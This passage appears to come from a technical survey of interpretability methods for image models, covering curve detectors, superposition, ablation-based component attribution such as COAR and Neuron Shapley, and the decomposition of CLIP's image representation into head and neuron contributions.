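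The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are probably the best-studied units in any image model. They are ten neurons in an early layer called 3b that respond to curves at different angles. Nick Cammarata and colleagues, who described them in *Curve Detectors* (2020), tested this explanation in several independent ways. The synthetic images and photographs that most activated the neurons showed curves. When the researchers drew artificial curves and varied the angle and radius, each neuron's response peaked near its own angle and faded on either side. When they rotated an image, the neurons responded in turn. They also traced how the weights build these neurons from detectors for lines and simpler curves in earlier layers, and later wrote weights by hand that produced similar neurons.

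### Naming units with language models

That amount of work is impossible for thousands of units, so researchers have automated the naming. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected people's descriptions of the image regions that most excite various units, and trained a model on them. For a unit with top regions E, their method looks for the description d with the highest value of

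log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term rewards a description that fits the regions. The second penalises phrases, such as "objects", that would fit almost any unit. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no human descriptions. It uses CLIP to score how well each of several thousand words fits each image, then picks the word whose scores rise and fall with the unit's activation. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) had a model propose a name for a unit, generate or edit images to test it, and revise the name.

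A fluent name for a unit can still be wrong, so it should be tested by how well it predicts the unit's responses. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran such tests on neurons in a language model. A judge model that saw only a neuron's description distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The equivalent test for an image model would be to predict a unit's response to new photographs from its name alone.

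### Concept relevance propagation

A unit's name applies across all images, so it doesn't show whether the unit mattered for a particular zebra photograph or which part of the photograph it responded to. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) addressed both questions with concept relevance propagation, which draws a separate heatmap for each channel.

The method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which splits the zebra logit among the channels of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed, then splits each channel's share among its inputs in the same way, and so on down to the pixels. Achtibat and colleagues pause this procedure at a chosen layer, keep the share of one channel, set the others to zero, and then continue down to the pixels.

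Suppose the logit is 10, and at the chosen layer a stripe channel has a share of 6, a mane channel 3 and a grass channel 1. Keeping only the stripe channel gives a heatmap whose values sum to 6 and lie mostly on the flank, which shows both how much the stripes contributed and where they are. If every step passes on everything it receives, the three channels' heatmaps add up to the ordinary heatmap for the logit.

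Achtibat and colleagues also choose the example images for a channel by relevance, because a channel can be highly active in an image but contribute nothing to the class in question. If a channel responds to both stripes and radiator grilles, ranking photographs by its contribution to the zebra logit should put photographs of striped animals first.

The weaknesses of the underlying heatmaps remain, such as the sensitivity to colour coding that Clark and colleagues found in one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The label "stripes" is also reliable only to the extent that the channel has a single meaning.

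### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, which the AI company Anthropic (2023) defines as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than features stores the features as overlapping directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron represented only one.

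A drawing with two neurons shows how this could work. Plot the value of neuron 1 along the horizontal axis and that of neuron 2 along the vertical axis. With one feature per neuron, there are two arrows at right angles. To fit in a third feature, space three arrows 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a wheel:

- cat face: (1, 0)
- car front: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read off a feature by multiplying the two neuron values by the two numbers in the feature's arrow, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero. An image with only a cat face produces the activation (1, 0). The totals are 1 for the cat and −0.5 for both the car and the tree, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If a cat and a car appear together, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as only 0.5. If all three appear, the arrows cancel and every reading is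 zero.

This kind of storage works well when features seldom occur together, which is true of most things in photographs. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a great many arrows can be nearly perpendicular to one another, so the errors are much smaller than in the drawing. But individual neurons no longer have separate meanings. Neuron 1 changes with all three features, so a researcher who looks at it alone sees a mixture of them. Researchers began using sparse autoencoders largely to recover the arrows from such mixtures.

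The drawing depends on negative values, which InceptionV1's neurons cannot output because the network sets them to zero. Without negative values, three arrows would have to share the upper right quarter of the page, where the middle arrow looks the same as the outer two added together. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running lists of numbers to which each step of a transformer adds its result, where the need for compression is greater. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise.

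### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence as a co-author of the 2020 essay *Zoom In*. The new essay claims that neurons mostly group related things, and that researchers can study them directly without first untangling them.

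According to newsroomamerica.com (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

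Much of the evidence since then concerns language models. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. This neuron would look polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1%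 or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Another measure is how many neurons a model needs at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation that lists the active neurons therefore gets longer as the models grow.

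These results may not apply to image models. Unlike the neurons in InceptionV1, those in Qwen and Llama multiply two values together and can output negative numbers. An ImageNet classifier also has no vocabulary that could be used to interpret what a neuron adds.

Cammarata's essay does contain separate evidence from vision, including a new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron, which the journalist 高 (2026) describes in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Cammarata's team constrained feature visualisation to stay close to the way real images activate the neuron, and looked for what suppresses it most. They found that it responds to V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames and the jets of water from fireboats, and that round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. *Zoom In* had also shown a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata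 now thinks those neurons detect symmetrical things that face the camera. ImageNet contains far more dogs than cars, which would explain why the synthetic images looked like dogs.

"V shape" is a broad description, and a broad enough one can fit almost any set of images after the fact. The suppressing images make this label more credible, because a vague label would not have predicted them. Drawn V shapes of varying angle and size would test the label as strictly as drawn curves tested the curve detectors.

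Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved versions. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were still mostly easy to interpret, though smaller ones had neurons for coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The original's late layers may therefore be confusing more because its 2014 design trained poorly than because neural networks in general are hard to interpret.

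The most direct test of superposition was to remove neurons. 高 reports that Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no connections that let information bypass this layer, so superposition should have packed unrelated features into the ten neurons. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, combining the roles of the ten original curve detectors. This is good evidence against arbitrary packing in that layer but weaker evidence against superposition elsewhere, because under the theory, a network can also drop its less useful features when it runs out of space.

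There is also evidence on the other side from the same early layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to them and found curve detectors that are missing from the well-studied family of neurons. It also found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. The additional curve detectors might be compatible with Cammarata's account, because a curve at an in-between angle could activate two neighbouring curve neurons, which are related units. The contribution of the seemingly uninterpretable neurons is harder to reconcile with it. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

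## Measuring each component's effect by switching components off

We can name a filter accurately without knowing how much the model's output depends on it. Researchers measure this dependence by switching the filter off, or ablating it, and recording how the output for the same photograph changes. This works for any component, including one that responds to a confusing mixture of things.

The simplest version, leave-one-out, ablates one component at a time. It breaks down when two components do the same job.

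### Two redundant filters

Suppose an output is 1 if either of two filters is on, and 0 if both are off. Switching off just one filter changes nothing because the other is still on. Leave-one-out therefore gives both filters a score of zero, although the output depends entirely on them.

Another approach is to run the network in all four on-off settings and fit a linear formula to the results:

output ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

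Here x₁ is 1 when filter 1 is on and 0 when it is off, and likewise for x₂. The least-squares fit has w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = 0.25.

| Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Actual output | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1.25 |
| on | off | 1 | 0.75 |
| off | on | 1 | 0.75 |
| off | off | 0 | 0.25 |

Both filters now get credit, but every prediction is off by 0.25. No other weights would make the formula exact, because switching off filter 1 lowers the output by 0 or 1, depending on whether filter 2 is on, while a linear formula always subtracts the same amount.

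### The COAR algorithm

Shah and colleagues treat component attribution as a prediction task of this kind. For each image, the scores should predict the correct-class margin after the ablation of any set of components. A network with thousands of filters has far too many on-off settings to try, so their algorithm, COAR (component attribution via regression), uses a random sample:

1. Choose a random set of components of a fixed size, such as 5% of the total, and set their weights to zero.
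2. Run the ablated network on the image and record the margin.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times with new random sets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components were intact. Its coefficients are the scores.

The fixed size of the ablated set affects what the scores mean. If we always ablated exactly one of the two redundant filters, the output would be 1 every time and the regression couldn't measure their effects. When COAR ablates 5% of the components in a large network, a filter's partner is also off in only about one in twenty of the trials in which the filter is off. Each filter would then score about 0.05 instead of 0.5. COAR's scores therefore measure effects in a mostly intact network, where redundant components matter little.

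### Accuracy and cost

Shah and colleagues applied COAR to three networks. CIFAR-10, which they used for the smallest, is a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

| Network | Components | Share ablated per trial | Trials per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

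They then ablated new random sets of components and compared the true margins with the predicted ones. On ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best of four rival methods. A linear fit would therefore account for about 42% of the variation in the margins with COAR and about 12% with leave-one-out. On ResNet-18, COAR's correlation was 0.74, but it fell to 0.68 when they ablated 15% of the components instead of the 10% used for fitting.

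Additive scores therefore predict much more than one might expect for a network full of thresholds, but they leave over half the variation on ResNet-50 unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation must come from interactions like the one between the redundant filters. Some may come from sampling error, since the regression estimates 22,720 scores from 100,000 trials.

Each trial is one forward pass (one run of the network on the image). COAR takes 100,000 passes to explain a single photograph with ResNet-50, whereas leave-one-out takes about 22,700. But COAR still beat leave-one-out on ResNet-50 with a fifth of its usual trials, so it can be more accurate with fewer passes. On ResNet-18, the same cut in trials lowered the correlation by only about 0.05. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, a 2024 paper, extends the linear approach to image generators and scores how much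 each parameter contributes to producing a concept.

### Editing a model by ablation

Scores that predict the effects of ablation should also help researchers choose which components to ablate to change a particular behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested this with COAR-Edit. For each component, the procedure takes the difference between the average score on a few target images and the average on reference images, then divides it by its standard error. It then ablates the components with the most extreme values, without retraining.

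| Goal of the edit | Components ablated | Accuracy on target images | Effect on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% → 20% | overall accuracy preserved |
| Recognise waterbirds on land | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% | average accuracy preserved |
| Recognise blond hair in men | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% | overall test accuracy down 5% |
| Ignore a planted blue square | 25 filters, about 1% | 37% → 84% | change of at most 1% |
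| Ignore misleading text | 300 of 82,944 | 51% → 89% | accuracy preserved |

The edits for waterbirds and blond hair reduce the networks' reliance on shortcuts. Background is a misleading clue to the type of bird in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and gender is one to hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Overall accuracy fell in the CelebA network, so its ablated filters evidently also contributed to correct predictions.

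The researchers created the blue-square shortcut themselves by adding the square to half the airplane pictures in the training data. The network then learned to label other pictures with the square as airplanes. The last edit concerns CLIP, which can mistake a household object for a taxi if the word "taxi" appears in the picture. Shah and colleagues chose the components for this edit using computer-generated text, but the edit also raised accuracy on photographs with real written labels from 54% to 86%.

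These results are good evidence that COAR finds components that matter for a chosen behaviour. Each edit in the table used at most 25 target images, which is convenient, but other images might have led to different components. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report that swapping a few examples for equally suitable ones can change which components a method selects, although they tested other selection methods, not COAR.

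Their remedy is to repeat the selection on many random subsets of the examples and treat each run as a vote on each component. The procedure keeps a component if the share of votes for it exceeds a threshold τ, excludes it if the share against exceeds τ, and otherwise leaves it undecided. If each run drops every image with probability p, a decision holds, with high statistical confidence, for any

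r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, removals or swaps of examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for instance, r is 5. In tests on ResNets and a vision transformer, the selected parts of the networks were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images than those chosen without voting, with up to 41% fewer neurons.

### Neuron Shapley

The Shapley value is a different way to share credit between redundant components. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used it to divide a network's performance among its filters.

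In the example with two redundant filters, whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 0.5. The values sum to the full output of 1 without an intercept.

Ghorbani and Zou measured performance by accuracy over many images, whereas COAR scores one image at a time. They computed values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, using two shortcuts. Ablating about 10% of the filters at random ruins the network, so they counted the effect of ablating any more as zero. They also took extra samples only for filters whose estimates were too close to the top-100 cut-off to tell which side they fell on. The calculation still needed about 45 million forward passes and 21 hours on a cluster of 100 machines. COAR could explain about 450 photographs with that many passes. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) describes exact computation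 as still too demanding to be practical and uses the same kind of sampling.

The Shapley values were concentrated in a few filters. Ablating the top 10 filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 cut it to 8%, while ablating 20 random filters made no difference. The researchers also looked for filters that mattered to one class but not to the network as a whole. For "zebra", one critical filter responded to diagonal stripes. For "dumbbell", one responded to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with visible arms, probably because dumbbells and arms often appear together in photographs. In the four classes they examined, ablating the filters with the highest Shapley values generally did more damage than ablating those chosen by leave-one-out.

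Shah and colleagues compared COAR with four other methods but not with Neuron Shapley, so their results do not show which of the two better predicts the effects of new ablations.

### Gradient approximations

Derivatives provide a much faster estimate. *From What to How* (2025) approximates the effect of zeroing a component of CLIP as

effect ≈ a × ∂y/∂a

where a is the component's activation and y is the output. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all components at once. In contrast, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that replacing activations directly takes a separate forward pass for each component.

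As with pixels, the derivative describes only a small change. Suppose the redundant pair's output is the smaller of 1 and a₁ + a₂, and both activations are 1. A slight change in either activation has no effect, so both filters score zero, as they do with leave-one-out. Averaging the derivative as both activations rise together from 0 to 1 solves the problem in this case. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, which gives each filter 0.5.

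Path averaging is less successful in real networks. Ghorbani and Zou compared their Shapley values with neuron conductance, a method based on integrated gradients. They had to ablate the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values to reduce Inception-v3 to random guessing, but about twice as many when they chose filters by conductance. Conductance didn't take less computation either, because averaging along a path for every filter required about 46 million gradient computations. In the COAR experiments, conductance scores correlated weakly with the true effects on all three networks.

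In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) tested gradient approximations on vision transformers. They scored the connections between components instead of the components, and looked for a small set that could still recognise a class. Connections chosen by plain gradients did little better than random ones. Path averaging helped, but the best method tested the connections one after another and removed those that could be lost with little harm. On ViT-B, it kept nearly perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the connections, about a tenth as many as path averaging needed for similar accuracy. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also got more faithful results from corrected gradients than from plain ones. Plain gradients are therefore a poor substitute for ablation in these models, though they may be useful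 for a first screening.

### What to put in a component's place

Shah and colleagues stress that ablation replaces a component's output instead of removing the component. Later layers still receive a value in place of that output, and it may be one they never received during training. The result of an ablation therefore depends on the replacement value.

If a filter's output is between 9 and 11 for every photograph, zero ablation lowers the input to the next layer by about 10. This could badly disrupt the network, even though the filter hardly distinguishes one photograph from another. Mean ablation would replace the output with its average of 10, which would change very little. Zero ablation therefore measures how much the model relies on the filter's whole output, including the constant part, while mean ablation measures how much it relies on the differences between images.

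Ghorbani and Zou chose mean ablation so that later layers would still receive their usual average input. In language models, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive because more components had to be kept to preserve performance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares further options, including replacing a component's output with its value on another input or with a constant chosen by optimisation.

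COAR uses zero ablation by default. As a check, Shah and colleagues instead halved the activations of the chosen filters in ResNet-18. The scores were similar to the originals and also predicted the effects of zeroing. This suggests that the scores do not depend on setting activations to exactly zero. But halving and zeroing both shrink a filter's output, so the check does not show that mean ablation would give the same scores.

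Żukowska and colleagues took their replacement values from a copy of the picture in which software had replaced the object with background. For the zebra photograph, this copy would show only grass. Components that respond only to the grass would activate about as strongly in both pictures, so replacing their values would have little effect, even if the model used the grass as evidence for "zebra". The researchers chose this design to focus on the object, so it is unsuitable for finding shortcuts in the background.

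To counter the effect of misleading text in images on CLIP, they also tried subtracting only the part of selected components' activations that the text had added, instead of switching whole components off. The share of successful attacks with large text fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%.

### Backup components and interactions

Some redundant components are backups, which do nothing until another component fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a well-known case in the language model GPT-2 small. When a sentence says that John gives a drink to someone, and Mary is the only other person present, three attention heads help the model produce the word "Mary". Ablating all three changed the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated.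 Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component if researchers know only its activation, its derivative and the effect of ablating it alone. They therefore measure each component's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating the main components, and use the increase as its score. In the two-filter example, ablating filter 2 has no effect at first but lowers the output by 1 once filter 1 is off, so its score is 1. In GPT-2, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. The method requires researchers to know the main components in advance.

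Vision transformers also contain redundancy. According to *Pruning as a Lens* (2026), a substantial share of their attention heads are duplicated or inactive for any given task. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search for the same class with different images, 60% to 80% of the connections found in either of two results appeared in both. They attribute the differences to redundant routes through the network, though some could come from the choice of images.

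Another way to handle redundancy is to add interaction terms to the linear formula. For the two filters, one extra term makes it exact:

output = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

*ProxySPEX* (2025) estimates such terms for attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. The model answered more questions correctly when the researchers kept only the heads ranked highest by ProxySPEX than when they kept only those ranked highest by a linear fit.

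*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that modelling interactions is unnecessary when the aim is only to find the most important heads. With 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads of the same model, its linear method found heads used for mathematics about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads. Five hundred is few for ProxySPEX, whose developers used 5,000 for similar searches. The findings are compatible if a linear fit is good enough to find a few important heads but not to predict what happens when many components are switched off together. Shah and colleagues also suggest trying non-linear models, such as decision trees, to improve COAR's predictions.

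### Large effects without a clear meaning

Shah and colleagues also randomly selected some of ResNet-50's filters and looked at the images on which each scored highest. One filter's images showed purple flowers, another's watch faces and a third's glass-shaped objects. The images for two other filters had no obvious common subject. For filters like these, COAR can estimate how much an ablation would change the margin, but it cannot identify which visual property the network would lose.

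## Splitting an image representation into contributions from heads and neurons

COAR gives each component a number, which doesn't show what visual property the component adds. In CLIP, a component's contribution is also a vector in the space shared by images and text, so researchers can compare it with phrases. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this to split CLIP's representation of an image into parts and label them.

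### The representation as a sum

A vision transformer's final class token is a running total of its starting value and the outputs of all the attention and neuron steps. CLIP multiplies this total by a matrix P to move it into the shared space. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so

image representation = Pz + Σ P × (attention output) + Σ P × (neuron output)

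where z is the class token's starting value and both sums run over the layers.

The attention output splits further. A single head adds

Σᵢ αᵢWzᵢ

to the class token. Here zᵢ is the list at position i when the layer begins, αᵢ is the attention weight that the class token gives to that position, and W is the head's own matrix of learned weights. Multiplying one of these terms by P gives the contribution of one position through one head. CLIP's ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 positions (256 patches and the class token), which makes 98,688 contributions of 768 numbers each. Adding them up over positions gives one vector per head, and adding them up over layers and heads gives one vector per position.

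The zebra logit depends on the dot product of the image representation with the vector for a phrase such as "an image of a zebra". Since the representation is a sum of contributions, this dot product is the sum of a separate score for each contribution, which is that contribution's dot product with the phrase vector. CLIP also divides by the length of the image representation, but this scales all of an image's scores equally.

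One step does not fit this scheme. Before multiplying by P, many versions of CLIP apply layer normalisation to the final total x:

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the numbers in x, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Gandelsman and colleagues run the model once, record μ and σ, and treat them as fixed for that image. The formula then only multiplies x by known numbers and adds a constant. They absorb the multiplier into P and divide the constant equally among the contributions. The resulting sum is exact for that image, but it would not exactly predict the output if a head's contribution were missing, because μ and σ would change too.

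### Which layers contribute directly

To find which terms matter, the researchers replaced some with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. These replacements affect only the final sum, so they measure a component's direct effect, whereas COAR's ablations also change what later layers receive.

Replacing all the neuron terms lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the attention terms of every layer except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four reduced accuracy drastically. Most of the direct contributions therefore come from the 64 heads in the last four layers.

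### Describing a head with text

Gandelsman and colleagues label a head with an algorithm called TextSpan. It looks for phrases whose directions account for most of the variation in the head's contribution from one image to the next:

1. Record the head's contribution for many images.
2. For each phrase in a large pool, take the dot product of its vector with every recorded contribution, and compute the variance of the results.
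3. Select the phrase with the highest variance.
4. Remove that phrase's direction from the contributions and from all the other phrases.
5. Return to step 2 until there are enough phrases.

Suppose each of a head's contributions is a pair of numbers, and the pairs for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The pool has three phrases.

| Phrase | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector without "red" | Variance, round 2 |
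|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 9 | – | – |
| crimson | (0.96, 0.28) | 8.37 | (0, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| bright | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

TextSpan selects "red" first. After step 4, little of "crimson" is left, so the algorithm selects "bright" second, and "red" and "bright" together account for all the variance. A simple ranking would put "crimson" second, although it adds almost nothing to "red".

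For the real heads, ChatGPT wrote a pool of 3,498 general image descriptions. The researchers kept only the part of each late head's contribution that lay along the directions of the 60 phrases selected for that head, and replaced everything else in the sum with averages. Accuracy was 72.8%, close to the original 75.3%, and higher than with common English words or random directions. The phrases cover most of the output that matters for ImageNet. This doesn't prove that each phrase correctly describes its direction, since directions can cover a space even if their labels are poor.

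### Heads with a speciality

Many heads had top phrases that centred on one property. The table shows four of them and one that did not.

| Layer and head | Apparent role | Examples from the top five phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 1 | shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An oval" |
| 22, 8 | letters | "A photo with the letter V" |
| 23, 10 | counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
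| 21, 11 | geographic location | "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| 21, 4 | unclear | "Dramatic skies", "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge" |

The images that scored highest for a head's top phrase generally matched that phrase. A head's contribution can also be used to measure how similar images are in a single property. Given one photograph, a colour head retrieved others with black-and-white objects, and a counting head retrieved others with two objects.

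Later work supports the idea that heads specialise. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites another study that found letter-reading heads in late layers. *Head Pursuit* (2025) found that intervening on a few heads selected by a related method significantly disrupted image classification in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.

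Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three reasons why some heads have no clear role: the head may not represent a coherent property, the pool may lack a phrase for it, or several heads may have a clear role only in combination. Like Network Dissection, TextSpan can only return descriptions it was given. The researchers also asked ChatGPT for extra phrases about patterns they had already noticed, such as colours and letters, which makes heads for those properties easier to identify than heads for properties they hadn't noticed.

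A label for a whole head can also be too coarse. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, point out that TextSpan's labels depend on the chosen images and do not show which directions within a head carry which concept. Their method uses no images. It splits a head's matrix W into 64 pairs of directions. In each pair, one direction describes what the head picks up from its input and the other describes what it adds to the total. They found that one direction in layer 23 stands for shades of red. They describe each direction with a weighted sum of several phrases because a single phrase can mislead. If a direction stands for "red apple" but the pool contains only "red" and "apple", the nearest phrase captures only half the meaning.

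### Removing a misleading background

If the labels are right, ablating the heads labeled as representing location should make CLIP rely less on backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on the Waterbirds dataset, where CLIP tends to misclassify birds pasted onto the wrong kind of background. They read the phrases describing each head, marked the heads that seemed to represent locations, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. The table shows accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

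| CLIP model | Original | Location heads ablated | 10 random heads ablated (best of 5 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Ablating the location heads helped all three models. ViT-L gained 25 points, though the best random ablation alone gained 10. Removing the location heads also lowered accuracy for waterbirds on water, where the background is a helpful clue. The drop was only one point in ViT-L, but accuracy in ViT-H fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

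In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that summarising each head's phrases by hand takes a lot of work and is often inconclusive. They look only at birds on mismatched backgrounds, and compare the heads' contributions when CLIP is wrong with those when it is right. This identifies heads that stand out in the wrong predictions, which are likely to represent the background, without using text labels.

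### Contributions by position

Adding up the contributions from each image patch gives a heatmap for any phrase. A patch's score is the dot product of its total contribution with the phrase's embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues used these heatmaps to outline objects in 4,276 ImageNet pictures and compared the results with hand-drawn outlines. They classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for Grad-CAM, the best of six other methods on this measure. The average intersection over union was 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for the best other method on that measure. *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses the same contributions to obtain features for individual patches without further training.

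Heatmaps can also show a single head's contribution to a single phrase. For one photograph, the phrase "Photo taken in Paris, France" scored highest for a geographic head, and the score came from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

These heatmaps locate objects well, but that doesn't show that CLIP relied on the objects rather than the background. The positions in the heatmaps are also inexact, because attention in earlier layers has already mixed information between patches.

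### Neurons that act through later heads

Neurons can still matter even though the neuron terms have a near-zero direct effect. A neuron can add information to a patch's list, and a later head can then move that information to the class token. In the direct decomposition, this information counts entirely as the head's contribution.

Ablating the neuron and running the rest of the model would include such indirect effects, but other neurons often make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead trace the path from a neuron through the later heads to the output. A neuron's second-order effect is

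Σ (pᵢ × αᵢ) × (PWw)

summed over all positions and all heads in later layers. Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, αᵢ is the attention that the class token gives that position in a later head, W is that head's matrix, and w is the list that the neuron adds when its activation is 1. The second bracket is a fixed vector for each neuron and head. If a neuron has an activation of 2 at a flank patch and a later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.3, the path adds 0.6 times the vector.

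In CLIP's 12-layer ViT-B/32, second-order effects were strongest for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the heads with the largest direct effects. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with averages lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while ablating the neurons' full effects lowered it only to 52.3%. The smaller drop is consistent with other components compensating.

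A single direction per neuron, scaled for each image, could replace the second-order effects of a layer with a negligible loss of accuracy. The main direction explained only 48% of the variance in layer 9, so the remaining variance apparently matters little for ImageNet classification.

The researchers then described each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of phrases. Many neurons combined unrelated concepts. One had positive weights for both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most showed boats and cars. To test the descriptions, the researchers looked for words that shared neurons with the wrong class and used those words to generate pictures meant to mislead CLIP. On average, 22.7 of 100 generated dog pictures made CLIP choose "deer" over "dog", compared with 0.3 when the researchers picked neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, only 5 to 8 pictures in 100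 fooled CLIP. The descriptions therefore predict some of CLIP's mistakes.

The second-order formula also leaves out some of a neuron's effects, such as changing which patches a later head attends to or activating other neurons.

### Pairs of neurons and heads

CLIP also comes in versions built on ResNet, which set negative totals to zero after each block, so their image representation can't be written as a sum over all layers. But their final layer uses attention heads to combine the image positions, where an ordinary ResNet takes an average. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) splits the output of this layer into contributions from pairs of one neuron (here, a channel of the last convolutional block) and one head.

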